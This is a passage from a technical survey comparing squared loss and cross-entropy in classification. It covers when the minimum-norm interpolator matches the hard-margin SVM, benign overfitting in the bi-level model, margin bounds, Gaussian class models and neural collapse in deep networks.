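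Muthukumar and colleagues use the term effective overparameterisation for the extent to which the data behave as if they had many more dimensions than examples. Their general condition requires the effective dimensions d₂ and d_∞ to be well above n² log n and n^(3/2) log n, respectively. Hsu and colleagues reduced these thresholds to n and n log n.

The original condition was stricter than necessary. One of Muthukumar and colleagues' experiments used 529 examples and 12,167 Gaussian features, 23 of which had a larger variance than the others. All the examples became support vectors once the variance of those 23 fell to about seven times that of the rest, even though the theorem did not yet guarantee it.

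Having many more features than training points does not guarantee that the SVM and the interpolator are the same function. Hsu and colleagues plot two models that use Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of a single input. Each has 32,769 features and 32 training points, but they differ in how much weight they give to high frequencies. In one, the effective dimensions d₂ and d_∞ are about 108 and 22, all 32 points are support vectors, and the SVM and the interpolator are the same function. In the other, the effective dimensions are 3.2 and 2.2, only 18 points are support vectors, and the two functions are visibly different.

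### More than two classes

With k classes, the model has one weight vector per class. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches a multi-class SVM, which has the smallest-norm weights for which the true class's output exceeds every other output by at least 1. Setting all these differences to 1 does not determine the outputs themselves, so the two-class argument does not apply directly.

In *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification*, Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis (2021) found a condition under which the SVM exactly reproduces a vector z_c for each class c. With k classes, z_c has one entry per training example: 1 − 1/k if the example belongs to class c and −1/k otherwise. The condition is that, for every class, each entry of K⁻¹z_c has the same sign as the corresponding entry of z_c. With three classes, the SVM then outputs 2/3 for a training example's true class and −1/3 for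 each of the other two.

Squared loss with one-hot labels instead gives outputs of 1 and 0. The targets differ by 1/k for every class, so the two solutions' weight vectors also differ by the same vector for every class. All k outputs on any new input therefore shift by the same amount, so the same class has the largest output and the two losses give identical predictions.

The condition is harder to satisfy with more classes. For Gaussian features with equal variances and labels drawn from a softmax model, Wang and colleagues prove that it holds with high probability if d exceeds a constant times k²n log(kn). In simulations with 1,000 features and three to six classes, the share of examples with these exact outputs depended on k and n as this formula predicts.

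With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images, k²n log(kn) is about 27 trillion. The theorem's condition on the number of features is sufficient but not necessary, so the two losses may agree with far fewer features when the data have a favourable structure. But that condition alone cannot explain why squared loss and cross-entropy reached similar accuracy on ImageNet.

### Kernels and less idealised data

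The results so far mostly assume independent features, which is unrealistic for kernel methods because they compute many, or even infinitely many, features from the same input. Fourier features are an example. Muthukumar and colleagues first noticed the match with Fourier features, but their theorem does not cover them.

Kaushik, McRae and colleagues (2023) proved in *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* that the solutions can also coincide for such dependent features. They assume that f∗(x) = 2η(x) − 1, the function that minimises squared loss, is a combination of a limited number of leading features, rather than allowing arbitrary labels. The interpolator fitted to all but one example is then close to a shrunken version of f∗. Since f∗ lies between −1 and 1, the output at the omitted example stays below 1 if the remaining error is small enough, and the example passes the leave-one-out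 test.

In their main example with bounded features, such as Fourier features, the proof requires more than about n³ features, or a million for 100 examples. This is less of an obstacle for kernels than for ordinary linear models, because a kernel method doesn't have to compute the features individually. Kaushik and colleagues also improved the conditions for independent features. They found cases not covered by earlier results in which the SVM and the interpolator coincide and the interpolator approaches f∗ itself as n grows.

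Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, relax other assumptions to allow data with heavier tails, in which some examples can be much longer than others. They show that the examples only have to be nearly orthogonal, not similar in length. Heavy tails make near-orthogonality harder to guarantee, however. If the features have equal variances and only their fourth moments are bounded, the number of features in their result has to grow as n² instead of n log n.

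*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) extends the analysis of Hashimoto and colleagues to classifiers with an intercept. The intercept adds conditions on the dimension, which are strictest when some labels are wrong. If the features have equal variances, the existing conditions imply the new ones, but with unequal variances the requirements can become stricter.

### How slowly cross-entropy reaches its limit

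The theorems apply to the classifiers that training approaches in the limit, but training in practice stops after finitely many steps. The distance to the interpolator shrinks exponentially with squared loss, whereas the weights under cross-entropy grow only logarithmically with the number of steps, as Wang and colleagues note, and their direction can take extremely long to settle.

The two-point example shows how long this takes. Suppose training starts from zero, takes very small steps and minimises the sum of the losses on the two points. Let t be the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With squared loss, the weights are within 1 degree of their final direction at about t = 9. With cross-entropy, the first weight grows roughly as log t, while the second levels off at about 0.5. The angle from the SVM direction is therefore about 0.5/log t radians, which is 6 degrees at t =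 100 and 3 degrees at t = 10,000. It does not fall to 1 degree until t is about 2 trillion.

This is less of a problem when the examples are nearly orthogonal. When training starts from zero, the first gradient step is in the direction of the sum of yᵢxᵢ under both losses. If the examples are exactly orthogonal and equally long, the weights keep this direction throughout training under both losses, so the classifiers agree from the first step. With 100 examples, 4,704 Gaussian features and labels independent of the features, the first step is typically about 8 degrees from the shared limit. So in the setting of the theorem, the two classifiers are similar long before cross-entropy comes close to its limit.

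### From linear models to deep networks

The theorem helps explain why Hui and Belkin found similar results with the two losses. In these settings, squared loss leads to the same classifier that cross-entropy approaches, which contradicts the common assumption that squared loss must lead to a worse one. If that classifier predicts new data badly, both losses perform equally poorly.

But the match depends on both losses using the same fixed features. A deep network learns its features during training, and the loss affects which ones it learns. In Kornblith and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, features learned with one loss transferred much better than features learned with the other, so the two losses had not produced the same network. The match alone therefore does not explain why the networks had similar accuracy.

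Some of the networks in Hui and Belkin's experiments, such as EfficientNet, also did not fit all their training data with either loss. The theorem does not apply to these networks even approximately, because it assumes that squared loss fits every label exactly and that cross-entropy separates the classes.

Even with fixed features, the leave-one-out test is hard to pass when a model predicts well. If the outputs on unseen examples cluster around the correct labels of +1 and −1, some are likely to fall slightly beyond them, and one such example is enough to make the two solutions differ. Random, nearly orthogonal examples avoid this because each one provides little information about the others. Natural datasets contain many similar images or sentences, so an exact match is less likely, although the two classifiers could still make the same predictions on most inputs.

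## Predictors with high squared test loss and low classification error

Training with squared loss and training with cross-entropy can produce the same linear classifier, but how well that classifier scores depends on the loss used to test it. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that a model trained with squared loss can classify almost every new example correctly even when its squared loss on new data is no better than that of always predicting zero.

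In this setting, each example has a real-valued score z, a linear function of its features, and its label is the sign of z. The regression task is to predict z, and the classification task is to predict its sign. Both tasks use the minimum-norm interpolator, but the regression model is fitted to the scores and the classifier only to their signs.

### Survival and contamination

Suppose that z depends on only one feature and has mean 0 and variance 1. Always predicting zero then gives a squared loss of 1. If the features are independent Gaussians with mean zero, the output of any linear model on a new example has the form

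f(x) = SU × z + CN × v,

where v is a standard Gaussian variable independent of z. SU, the survival, is the fraction of the true signal that remains in the output. CN, the contamination, is the standard deviation of everything that the irrelevant features add. If feature j has variance λⱼ and weight wⱼ, CN is the square root of the sum of λⱼwⱼ² over the irrelevant features.

The error in predicting the score is z − f(x) = (1 − SU)z − CN × v. Since z and v are independent and have variance 1,

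squared test loss = (1 − SU)² + CN².

For classification, only the sign of f(x) matters. Think of (z, v) as a random point in the plane. Because both coordinates are standard Gaussians, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The true boundary is the line z = 0, and the model's boundary is the line SU × z + CN × v = 0. The model is wrong exactly when the point falls between the two lines. If SU is positive, the angle between them is arctan(CN/SU), so the share of points between them is that angle divided by π. This can also be written as

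classification error = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(SU/CN).

With SU = 0.1 and CN = 0.01, the squared loss is 0.9² + 0.01² ≈ 0.81, only slightly better than always predicting zero. But the signal is ten times as strong as the contamination, so the classification error is 3.2%. Multiplying all the weights by 10 would reduce the squared loss to 0.01 without changing any predicted class.

A low squared loss requires SU to be close to 1 and CN to be close to 0, but a low classification error requires only that CN be small compared with SU.

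### A model with a few favoured features

To find out when each condition holds, Muthukumar and colleagues used what they call the bi-level model, in which features have one of two variances. Three numbers determine how the model changes as the number of training examples, n, grows:

- p sets the number of features, n^p. It is greater than 1, so there are more features than examples.
- r sets the number of favoured features, n^r, which have a larger variance than the rest. It is less than 1, so there are fewer favoured features than examples.
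- q sets the share of the total variance that belongs to the favoured features, n^(−q). The larger q is, the less they stand out.

A minimum-norm model favours features with a large variance, because they need smaller weights to produce the same output. The score depends only on the favoured features, so the model retains more of the signal when those features carry it.

Muthukumar and colleagues proved that regression succeeds if q is below 1 − r, and that classification succeeds if q is below 1 − r + (p − 1)/2. With p = 3/2 and r = 1/2, these thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75. The table shows one value of q from each range. The variance ratios are for 529 examples and 12,167 features, of which 23 are favoured. The last two columns show the limits as n grows.

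| q | Variance of a favoured feature relative to the others | Squared loss of the regression model | Error of the classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 139 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 12.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1 | 50% |

In the middle row, the regression model becomes no better than always predicting zero, while the classifier's error goes to zero. The regression model fails because training selects a poor one of the many functions that interpolate the data. The training scores are exact and the model contains the correct function, so neither noise nor a limited model explains the failure.

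Convergence to these limits can be very slow. At q = 0.6, the survival in the regression model is roughly 1/(1 + n^0.1), which is 0.35 with 529 examples and still 0.20 with a million. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the classification error falls as n^(−0.15), so halving it takes about 100 times as many examples. But in Muthukumar and colleagues' simulations with 529 examples, the classification error stayed low over a wider range of q than the regression error did.

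### Why the sign is easier to recover

A simpler version with sines and cosines shows where the two limits come from. Suppose the true function is cos(x), and the training inputs are n equally spaced points, with n odd. At those points, the cosines with frequencies n − 1, n + 1, 2n − 1 and so on, which are called aliases in signal processing, have exactly the same values as cos(x). Any linear combination of cos(x) and its aliases therefore fits the training data perfectly if the coefficients add up to 1.

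Suppose there are m aliases, and the true feature is favoured by a factor λ. If a is the coefficient of the true feature and b that of each alias, the minimum-norm interpolator minimises a²/λ + mb² subject to a + mb = 1. The solution is

a = λ/(λ + m) and b = 1/(λ + m).

With m = 10,000 and λ = 1,000, the true feature's coefficient is 0.09. The aliases supply the other 0.91 of the output at the training points, where they all have the same value. At a new point, their values differ and mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of their combined contribution is √m × b, or about 0.009, times the typical size of a single feature.

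The survival is therefore 0.09 and the contamination 0.009, close to the example above. In general, the ratio of survival to contamination is λ/√m. Regression needs λ to be much larger than m (10,000 here), while classification only needs λ to be much larger than √m (100). In the bi-level model, λ is about n^(p−q−r) and m corresponds to n^(p−1), which gives the two limits on q.

When there are many irrelevant features, they thus absorb most of the signal, which makes regression fail. But the absorbed signal is spread across so many features that it causes little interference, so the range of q in which only classification succeeds widens as p grows.

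Muthukumar and colleagues proved that a model using these sines and cosines gives an output with the correct sign almost everywhere if it is fitted to real-valued targets. They did not determine whether classification fails above the upper limit, as it does with Gaussian features.

### Signs, flipped labels and the SVM

Fitting signs instead of scores discards information, but in the Gaussian model it reduces SU only to √(2/π), or about 0.80, when the signal would otherwise survive completely. Flipping a random share ν of the training labels also multiplies SU by 1 − 2ν, the same factor that Manwani and Sastry found for ordinary least squares. Neither factor depends on n, so the limits on q stay the same for any ν below 50%.

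Flipped labels still raise the error at a given sample size. If flipping 10% of the labels reduces SU from 0.1 to 0.08 and leaves CN at 0.01, the error in predicting the true sign rises from 3.2% to 4.0%.

The results carry over to cross-entropy when the hard-margin SVM equals the minimum-norm interpolator. Muthukumar and colleagues proved that the two are equal in the bi-level model when p is above 2 and q is above 3/2 − r. For example, with p = 3 and r = 1/2, the SVM's classification error goes to zero for q between 1 and 1.5 and to 50% for q above 1.5. Regression fails in both ranges.

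Their guarantee does not cover the example with p = 3/2, but for large n the example meets the weaker conditions that Hsu and colleagues later proved sufficient. Those conditions require the effective dimension d_∞ to exceed a threshold of n log n. In this model d_∞ is n^(q+r), which exceeds the threshold whenever q is above 1 − r. Gradient descent on cross-entropy therefore approaches the same classifier as squared loss throughout the range where only classification succeeds.

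### Margins do not predict the error

An older explanation for the success of classifiers that fit their training data perfectly is that they have large margins. For a linear classifier, the normalised margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. The hard-margin SVM maximises this distance, and in classical theorems the upper bound on the error shrinks as the normalised margin grows.

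Muthukumar and colleagues tested one such bound, which Bartlett and Mendelson published in 2002. Its main term is

4 × ‖w‖ × ‖X‖/n,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared feature values in the training set. When every example is a support vector, the normalised margin is 1/‖w‖.

With d features of equal variance, ‖w‖ is about √(n/d) and ‖X‖ is about √(nd). Adding features widens the margin but lengthens the examples by the same factor, so the term stays at about 4. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about the classification error.

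The margin did not even indicate whether the test error was rising or falling. Muthukumar and colleagues simulated two models with 32 training examples and increased the number of features. The normalised margin grew in both. In the first model, the features had equal variances and only one of them determined the label, so the added features were irrelevant, and the test error rose. The test error fell in the second model, where every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden variable, whose sign was the label, and adding features helped to average out the noise.

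Bounds that use every example's margin, not only the smallest, do not help here because all the margins are equal. Wang and colleagues describe a similar gap for data in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. With d features, margin bounds require the signal-to-noise ratio to grow faster than √d, but classification can succeed when the ratio grows only slightly faster than d^(1/4).

Muthukumar and colleagues object to using the existing bounds as an explanation, but they do not conclude that margins are irrelevant. For linear models, maximising the margin means minimising the length of the weight vector, which affects how well the model predicts.

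### Low squared loss is sufficient but not necessary

In the Gaussian model, a low squared loss guarantees a low classification error. If the squared loss is ε < 1, the error is at most arcsin(√ε)/π, so a squared loss of 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 3.2%. The converse is false, since a predictor with an error of 3.2% can also have a squared loss of 0.81.

This is not just because the regression model and the classifier have different targets. Suppose we judge the classifier by its squared distance from the true labels of +1 and −1. Its squared loss is then

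1 − 2√(2/π) × SU + SU² + CN².

With SU = 0.1 and CN = 0.01, the loss is 0.85, close to the loss of 1 from always predicting zero. Even a linear classifier that is never wrong has a squared loss of at least 1 − 2/π (about 0.36), because its outputs vary in size with the score, while the labels are always 1 or −1. At a loss of 0.36, the square-root bound allows an error rate of up to 60%, although the actual rate is zero.

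A high squared loss on new data is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is bad, because its outputs may just be too small. In the Gaussian model, the best rescaling of the weights reduces the squared loss for predicting the score to CN²/(SU² + CN²), which goes to zero whenever the classification error does.

However, finding the right scale requires some information about the scores. LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar (2025) proved in *Task Shift* that a model fitted only to signs cannot predict the scores for signals of every size, because doubling all the scores leaves the signs, and therefore the model, unchanged.

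A few real-valued scores can solve the problem if only a few features matter. LaBonte and colleagues use the classifier's largest weights to identify t relevant features, then fit ordinary least squares to those features alone. With m noisy scores, the squared loss is of order t/m. Without noise, t scores are enough to recover the function exactly. In their simulations, the method worked even where the minimum-norm interpolator failed at both tasks. It requires uncorrelated features and knowledge of either t or the features' variances.

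### How much depends on the assumptions

The formula for the squared loss requires only that the features be uncorrelated and have mean zero, but the arctangent formula requires Gaussian features. If the features aren't Gaussian, a small ratio of contamination to survival still makes errors rare, as long as the score is seldom very close to zero. Muthukumar and colleagues expected their results to extend to independent features with tails about as light as a Gaussian's, but not to kernel methods.

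The assumption that z depends on a single feature is less restrictive than it seems. The favoured features all have the same variance, so if z is a combination of several of them, rotating the coordinates turns that combination into a single feature. The rotation does not materially change the data distribution or the minimum-norm solution.

The requirement that the signal lie entirely within the favoured features matters much more. If half of the variance of z comes from an unfavoured feature, the classifier recovers only the favoured half, and its error approaches 25% instead of zero, even when q is small. If the whole signal is in an unfavoured feature, the classifier does no better than chance. The theorem therefore describes problems in which the features that vary most also contain the signal.

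The bi-level model also has so many unfavoured features that they always absorb label noise harmlessly, which leaves loss of signal as the only cause of failure. In real data, label noise may do harm too. Hashimoto and colleagues note that theorists have studied classification much less with noisy labels than with clean ones.

Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, replace the bi-level model's two variance levels with a general set of variances and allow noise in the score. They still assume Gaussian features and a signal along one principal direction of the data. The excess classification error again goes to zero exactly when CN/SU does, so the central condition does not depend on the bi-level model.

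Liu and Xia also show that adding features can affect the two tasks differently. In one construction, both tasks succeed with either of two groups of features, but regression fails when a model uses both groups together. In another, both tasks fail with either group alone, and only classification succeeds when the groups are combined. Combining features can also hurt classification. In one simulation, the excess classification error fell towards zero with each group alone but stayed near 40% with both.

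### Many classes

Subramanian, Arya and Sahai (2022) extended the bi-level model to k classes in *Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*. Each class has its own favoured feature, and an example belongs to the class whose feature has the largest value before the features are scaled to different variances. The linear model fits one-hot labels shifted to average zero.

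More classes make the problem harder because each class has fewer positive examples. With k classes, only about one in k of a class's labels is a 1, so survival falls by a factor of k. Contamination falls only by a factor of √k, because it depends on the square root of the labels' total squared size, so the ratio of survival to contamination also falls by a factor of √k. With 100 classes, the ratio is about a tenth of its value for a small, fixed number of classes. Subramanian and colleagues found that using k times as many training examples, with the same features, can make up for this.

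They proved that multi-class classification can succeed where regression fails, but only for p above 2, and they conjectured where the exact limit lies. Wu and Sahai (2023), in *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, proved a version of the conjecture that also covers the range where regression succeeds. If the number of classes grows as n^t, the error goes to zero when t is below both

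1 − r and p + 1 − 2 × max(1, q + r),

and to 100% when t is above either of them. An error near 100% is what random guessing gives when the number of classes keeps growing.

With p = 3/2 and r = 1/2, the number of classes can grow almost as fast as n^0.5 if q is below 0.5, and almost as fast as n^0.3 if q is 0.6. For a million examples, n^0.5 is 1,000 and n^0.3 is about 63, but the theorem gives growth rates, not exact numbers of classes. At q = 0.75 the limit on t reaches zero, which matches the two-class result.

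With many classes, a model can succeed at regression and still fail at classification. For example, when p = 1.5, r = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the model can learn a real-valued score that depends on the favoured features, but it fails to classify if the number of classes grows as n^0.5. This is consistent with the guarantee for two classes, because predicting one score accurately is a different task from ranking a growing number of class outputs correctly.

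These results are for squared loss, and they apply to cross-entropy only where the two losses lead to the same classifier. Subramanian and colleagues calculate that Wang and colleagues' condition guarantees this when t is below (q + r − 1)/2. For q = 0.6 and r = 0.5, this bound is 0.05, far below the 0.3 at which classification starts to fail.

Wu and Sahai also found that, where regression succeeds, a simpler classifier can handle more classes than the interpolator, which fits every label exactly. The simpler classifier uses the average of each class's training examples as that class's weight vector. With p = 1.2, r = 0.5 and q = 0.3, for instance, the number of classes can grow almost as fast as n^0.5 with averaging and n^0.2 with interpolation.

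## Gaussian classes and the last layer of deep networks

The proof that squared loss and cross-entropy lead to the same linear classifier requires far more features than training examples. Two other explanations for their similar accuracy do not require this. One applies when each class has a Gaussian distribution, and the other concerns the features that deep networks learn late in training.

### The right boundary from the wrong model

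Suppose two equally common classes are Gaussian, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix S. With unlimited data, the least-squares weight vector is E[xxᵀ]⁻¹E[yx]. Here E[yx] = μ and E[xxᵀ] = S + μμᵀ, so

w = (S + μμᵀ)⁻¹μ = S⁻¹μ/(1 + Δ), where Δ = μᵀS⁻¹μ.

The direction S⁻¹μ is Fisher's linear discriminant, along which the class means are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. Along it, each mean is √Δ standard deviations from the midpoint.

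For Gaussian classes, the log-odds are 2μᵀS⁻¹x, so the Bayes classifier also predicts the sign of μᵀS⁻¹x. Least squares therefore has the lowest possible error, even though a linear function is the wrong model for the class probabilities. The function that least squares approximates, f∗(x) = tanh(μᵀS⁻¹x), is an S-shaped curve between −1 and +1.

With a single feature of variance 1 and means at ±1, the fitted line is x/2. At x = 3 it outputs 1.5, while f∗ is 0.995. The line's excess squared risk is about 0.05, so the square-root bound allows an excess error of up to 22 percentage points, but the actual excess error is zero.

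This depends on the classes being equally common. If 90% of cases in the same example belong to class +1, the least-squares boundary is at −2.22, with an error rate of 8.9%, while the Bayes boundary is at −1.10, with an error rate of 7.0%. Minimising cross-entropy still gives the Bayes boundary, because the log-odds are still linear. With several features, least squares still finds the right direction, so moving the threshold would give the Bayes boundary. If the two classes have different covariances, the Bayes boundary is generally curved, and no linear classifier can match it.

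### Limited data

Mai and Liao (2020), in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that squared loss does better than cross-entropy on these Gaussian classes when data are limited, even though the logistic model is exactly right for them. They consider equally common classes with opposite means and a shared covariance, and let the number of examples n and the number of features d grow in a fixed ratio. Their theorems compare smooth convex losses with a negative slope at zero, including squared loss, cross-entropy and the exponential loss but not hinge loss.

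If n is larger than d and there is no penalty on the weights, squared loss has the lowest test error of all these losses with high probability. It also does at least as well as any linear combination of the classifiers from the other losses. The comparison covers only losses with a finite minimiser, which excludes cross-entropy when the training data are separable.

The proof looks at how strongly each example pulls on the weights. Let cᵢ be minus the slope of the loss at example i's margin. At the minimum the pulls balance, so the sum of cᵢyᵢxᵢ is zero. Mai and Liao show that the weight vector points along S⁻¹μ on average under every loss, so the losses differ only in their random error around that direction. The test error is approximately

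Q(Δ/√(Δ + (d/n)R)), where R = (average of cᵢ²)/(average of cᵢ)²

and Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The more even the pulls, the smaller R is and the lower the error.

The balance condition restricts the vector of pulls to the same subspace for every loss. Under squared loss, the pulls are proportional to 1 − mᵢ, where mᵢ is the margin, and the vector of these values is the projection of (1, 1, …, 1) onto that subspace. Any other loss gives a multiple of this projection plus a second vector that is orthogonal to it and has entries summing to zero. The second vector increases the average of cᵢ² without changing the average of cᵢ, so it can only raise R.

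How much this matters depends on the data. With Δ = 4, the Bayes error is 2.3%. When there are many examples per feature, R is about 5 for squared loss and 14.6 for cross-entropy. With 100 examples per feature, the error rate is roughly 0.07 percentage points above the Bayes error for squared loss and roughly 0.2 points above it for cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy does worse because examples with large margins have little effect on the weights, so the fit depends mostly on the few examples near the boundary. Squared loss also uses the distant examples. In the earlier example with four points on a line, the distant point's influence caused a mistake, but in Gaussian data, distant points help locate the boundary because each class's distribution has a known shape.

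### Adding a penalty on the weights

A squared penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² reduces the random error but usually tilts the average direction away from S⁻¹μ. The same λ produces a different tilt under each loss, so Mai and Liao compare losses at equal tilt. Squared loss again has the smallest random error, and it can produce every tilt that the other losses can. When each loss uses its own best λ, squared loss is therefore at least as accurate as the others, even with more features than examples.

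If S is a multiple of the identity matrix, the choice of loss makes no difference once the penalty is tuned. The penalty causes no tilt in this case, and the error is lowest as λ goes to infinity. In that limit, the weights shrink towards zero, all examples have equal influence, and every loss gives the direction of the sum of yᵢxᵢ.

The ranking of the losses also depends on how the labels are generated. Mai and Liao cite work by Taheri and colleagues in which the inputs come from a single Gaussian distribution and the labels depend on a linear score. Squared loss is not optimal in this setting, though it comes close when the labels follow a logistic model.

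### When the classes are not Gaussian

Mai and Liao's results also hold for many non-Gaussian distributions, as long as the difference between the class means is spread thinly over many independent directions. The score is then a sum of many small independent contributions, so it is approximately Gaussian.

The results can fail when a few directions carry most of the difference between the classes. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2025) studies features that are linear combinations of independent factors, only a few of which carry a signal. Factor k has the value s_k y + e_k, where y is the class label, s_k is the signal strength, and e_k is symmetric noise with variance 1. In the limit of large n and d, the error depends on the noise distribution of the informative factors but not on that of the others.

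Training with squared loss cannot take advantage of non-Gaussian noise, because in the limit the classifier depends only on the class means and covariances. It is the same classifier that Gaussian data with those means and covariances would give. With other losses, the classifier also depends on the rest of the distribution.

For example, suppose there are two informative factors with strengths 1.5 and 0.5. The first has noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the second has Gaussian noise. The first factor is 0.5 or 2.5 for class +1 and −0.5 or −2.5 for class −1, so its sign always identifies the class.

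With unlimited data, least squares still weights the two factors in the ratio 1.5 to 0.5, which would be ideal if both were Gaussian. When the first factor is 0.5 or −0.5, noise in the second reverses the prediction 2.3% of the time, so the overall error rate is 1.1%. Cross-entropy can approach zero only if the classifier relies on the first factor alone, which is enough to classify every example correctly.

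Mai and Liao simulated factors of these strengths with 200 features and 800 training examples. With the best penalty for each loss, logistic regression was more accurate than least squares. When they made the noise in the first factor Gaussian, logistic regression lost its advantage.

They found the same pattern with 512 training images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. For one pair of classes, the two leading factors had strongly skewed distributions, and squared loss did not give the best accuracy. They trained a least-squares classifier on artificial Gaussian data with the same class means and covariances as the images. It classified real test images practically as well as one trained on real images, so training with squared loss had used almost no information beyond those means and covariances. For a second pair, whose leading factors were closer to Gaussian, the other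 losses had little or no advantage.

Two pairs of classes cannot show how common each case is. In *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021) derived formulas for the error of linear classifiers on Gaussian classes under a wide range of convex losses. The formulas closely matched results on several real datasets, which is some evidence that the Gaussian case is relevant in practice. But the formulas can accurately predict the error under each loss even if squared loss is not the best choice.

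### Neural collapse

A deep network also ends in a linear classifier, but its earlier layers can reshape the features to suit the loss. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern in networks trained with cross-entropy well beyond the point where they fit their training data. They called it neural collapse, and it has four parts:

- The last-layer features of all training examples in a class gather at the class mean.
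- Measured from the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and are equally far apart, at the largest possible distance for their length.
- The last-layer weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class mean.
- The network predicts the class whose mean is nearest.

Three class means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. For K classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K − 1), so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.

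Han, Papyan and Donoho reported in 2021 that networks trained with squared loss collapse in much the same way. Zhou, Li and colleagues write in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) that this earlier work found collapse took fewer epochs with squared loss than with cross-entropy, and the networks were more robust to adversarial changes in their inputs.

Collapse also removes the causes of least squares' training errors with fixed features. If every example sits at its class mean, no distant example can shift the boundary so that others are misclassified. No class can lie directly between two others either, because no three class means are on a line.

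### Why the two losses share an optimum

Theorists usually explain collapse with the unconstrained features model. It treats each training example's feature vector as a free variable, on the assumption that a large network can produce almost any features. Training then minimises the average loss plus squared penalties on the features, the last-layer weights and the intercepts. We assume K equally common classes and at least K features.

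If each example's features are replaced with the mean features of its class, its output becomes the average output for that class. A convex loss therefore cannot rise on average, and the penalty on the features falls unless the features within each class were already equal. So at the optimum, all examples in a class have the same feature vector.

Second, both losses treat all the wrong classes alike, so the best outputs have one value for the true class and a common lower value for the rest. With squared loss and an unpenalised intercept, the intercept is 1/K, which leaves targets of 1 − 1/K for the true class and −1/K for the others. Under cross-entropy, the outputs are a and −a/(K − 1) for some positive a, which are in the same proportion as the squared-loss targets.

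Third, the weights and features have to produce these outputs at the lowest total penalty. They do so when each weight vector points along its class mean and the inner products between class means are proportional to the outputs. The means then have equal length, and the cosine between any two is −1/(K − 1). Both losses therefore lead to the same arrangement, though the classes may be farther apart under one loss than the other.

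This arrangement does not form if the penalties are too strong. Under squared loss, with n training examples and penalties λ_W on the weights and λ_H on the features, the optimal weights and features are all zero when nKλ_Wλ_H ≥ 1.

The objective is not convex, because it multiplies weights by features. But Zhou, Li and colleagues prove that, with more features than classes, squared loss has no bad local minima in this model. Any point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle with a downhill direction. Zhu and colleagues had earlier proved the same for cross-entropy. Gradient descent from a random start should therefore find a collapsed solution under either loss.

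### Where the shared optimum breaks down

Squared loss needs an intercept to produce strictly equally spaced class means. Without one, the means are at right angles to each other. Cross-entropy produces the strictly equal spacing with or without an intercept. The difference is mostly harmless, because subtracting the overall mean from the right-angled vectors restores that spacing and does not change which mean is nearest.

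Having too few features matters more. K equally spaced means need at least K − 1 dimensions, so ten classes need at least nine features. With only three, the squared loss is at least two-thirds that of the best constant prediction. When Zhou, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with squared loss, those with fewer than nine last-layer features fitted the training data less well and were less accurate on test images. With cross-entropy, accuracy was similar for every number of features they tried. Standard networks have more than enough features, typically 512 for the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 2,048 for ImageNet's 1,000.

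Even when the two losses share an optimum, training may reach it faster with one than with the other. To compare the training paths, Zhou, Li and colleagues fixed the last-layer weights in their collapsed arrangement and plotted each loss against the length and direction of one feature vector. Only the direction determines the predicted class. Ordinary squared loss changed steeply with length but barely with direction, while cross-entropy was steeper in direction over a large region. Rescaling squared loss, especially with a large target M for the true class, made its plot look more like cross-entropy's.

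This may be a second reason why rescaling helps, besides its effect on gradient size. In experiments with ResNet-18 on miniImageNet, which has 100 classes, raising either the target M or the weight k on the true class increased both collapse and test accuracy, which is consistent with this explanation. Zhou, Li and colleagues warn that the plots drastically simplify a problem in which features, weights and intercepts all change together.

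### Collapse and test accuracy

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022) argue in *Are All Losses Created Equal* that the choice of loss hardly affects test accuracy once a network is large enough and trained long enough to reach neural collapse. They compared cross-entropy, cross-entropy with label smoothing, rescaled squared loss (with k = 1 and M = 15) and focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at four widths and several training lengths, with three random seeds per setting.

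| Network and training | Largest accuracy gap between any two losses |
| --- | --- |
| One quarter of standard width, 100 epochs | 1.04 points |
| Twice standard width, 800 epochs | 0.36 points |

Features within a class were about a thousand times more spread out, relative to the distance between classes, in the small network than in the large one. The gap was therefore smaller where collapse was much stronger. But the larger network was also more accurate under every loss, which left less room for the losses to differ in accuracy. The experiment changed width, training time and collapse together, so it cannot show that collapse closed the gap. Zhou, You and colleagues also capped the size of the gradient in all runs, which should particularly help squared loss, whose gradient is otherwise unbounded.

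Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran objected in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) that collapse describes the training data. According to Zhou, You and colleagues, that paper found that the features of test examples do not collapse. Zhou, You and colleagues accept that collapse on the training set does not directly imply anything about new data, but they observed that in large networks it was still accompanied by nearly equal test accuracy.

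That reply is a weak explanation, because networks can collapse equally and still generalise differently. Zhou, Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with squared loss and three optimisers. All three runs collapsed, but their test accuracies differed notably. The researchers also cite experiments in which networks collapsed after training on random labels, even though such networks can do no better than chance on new examples.

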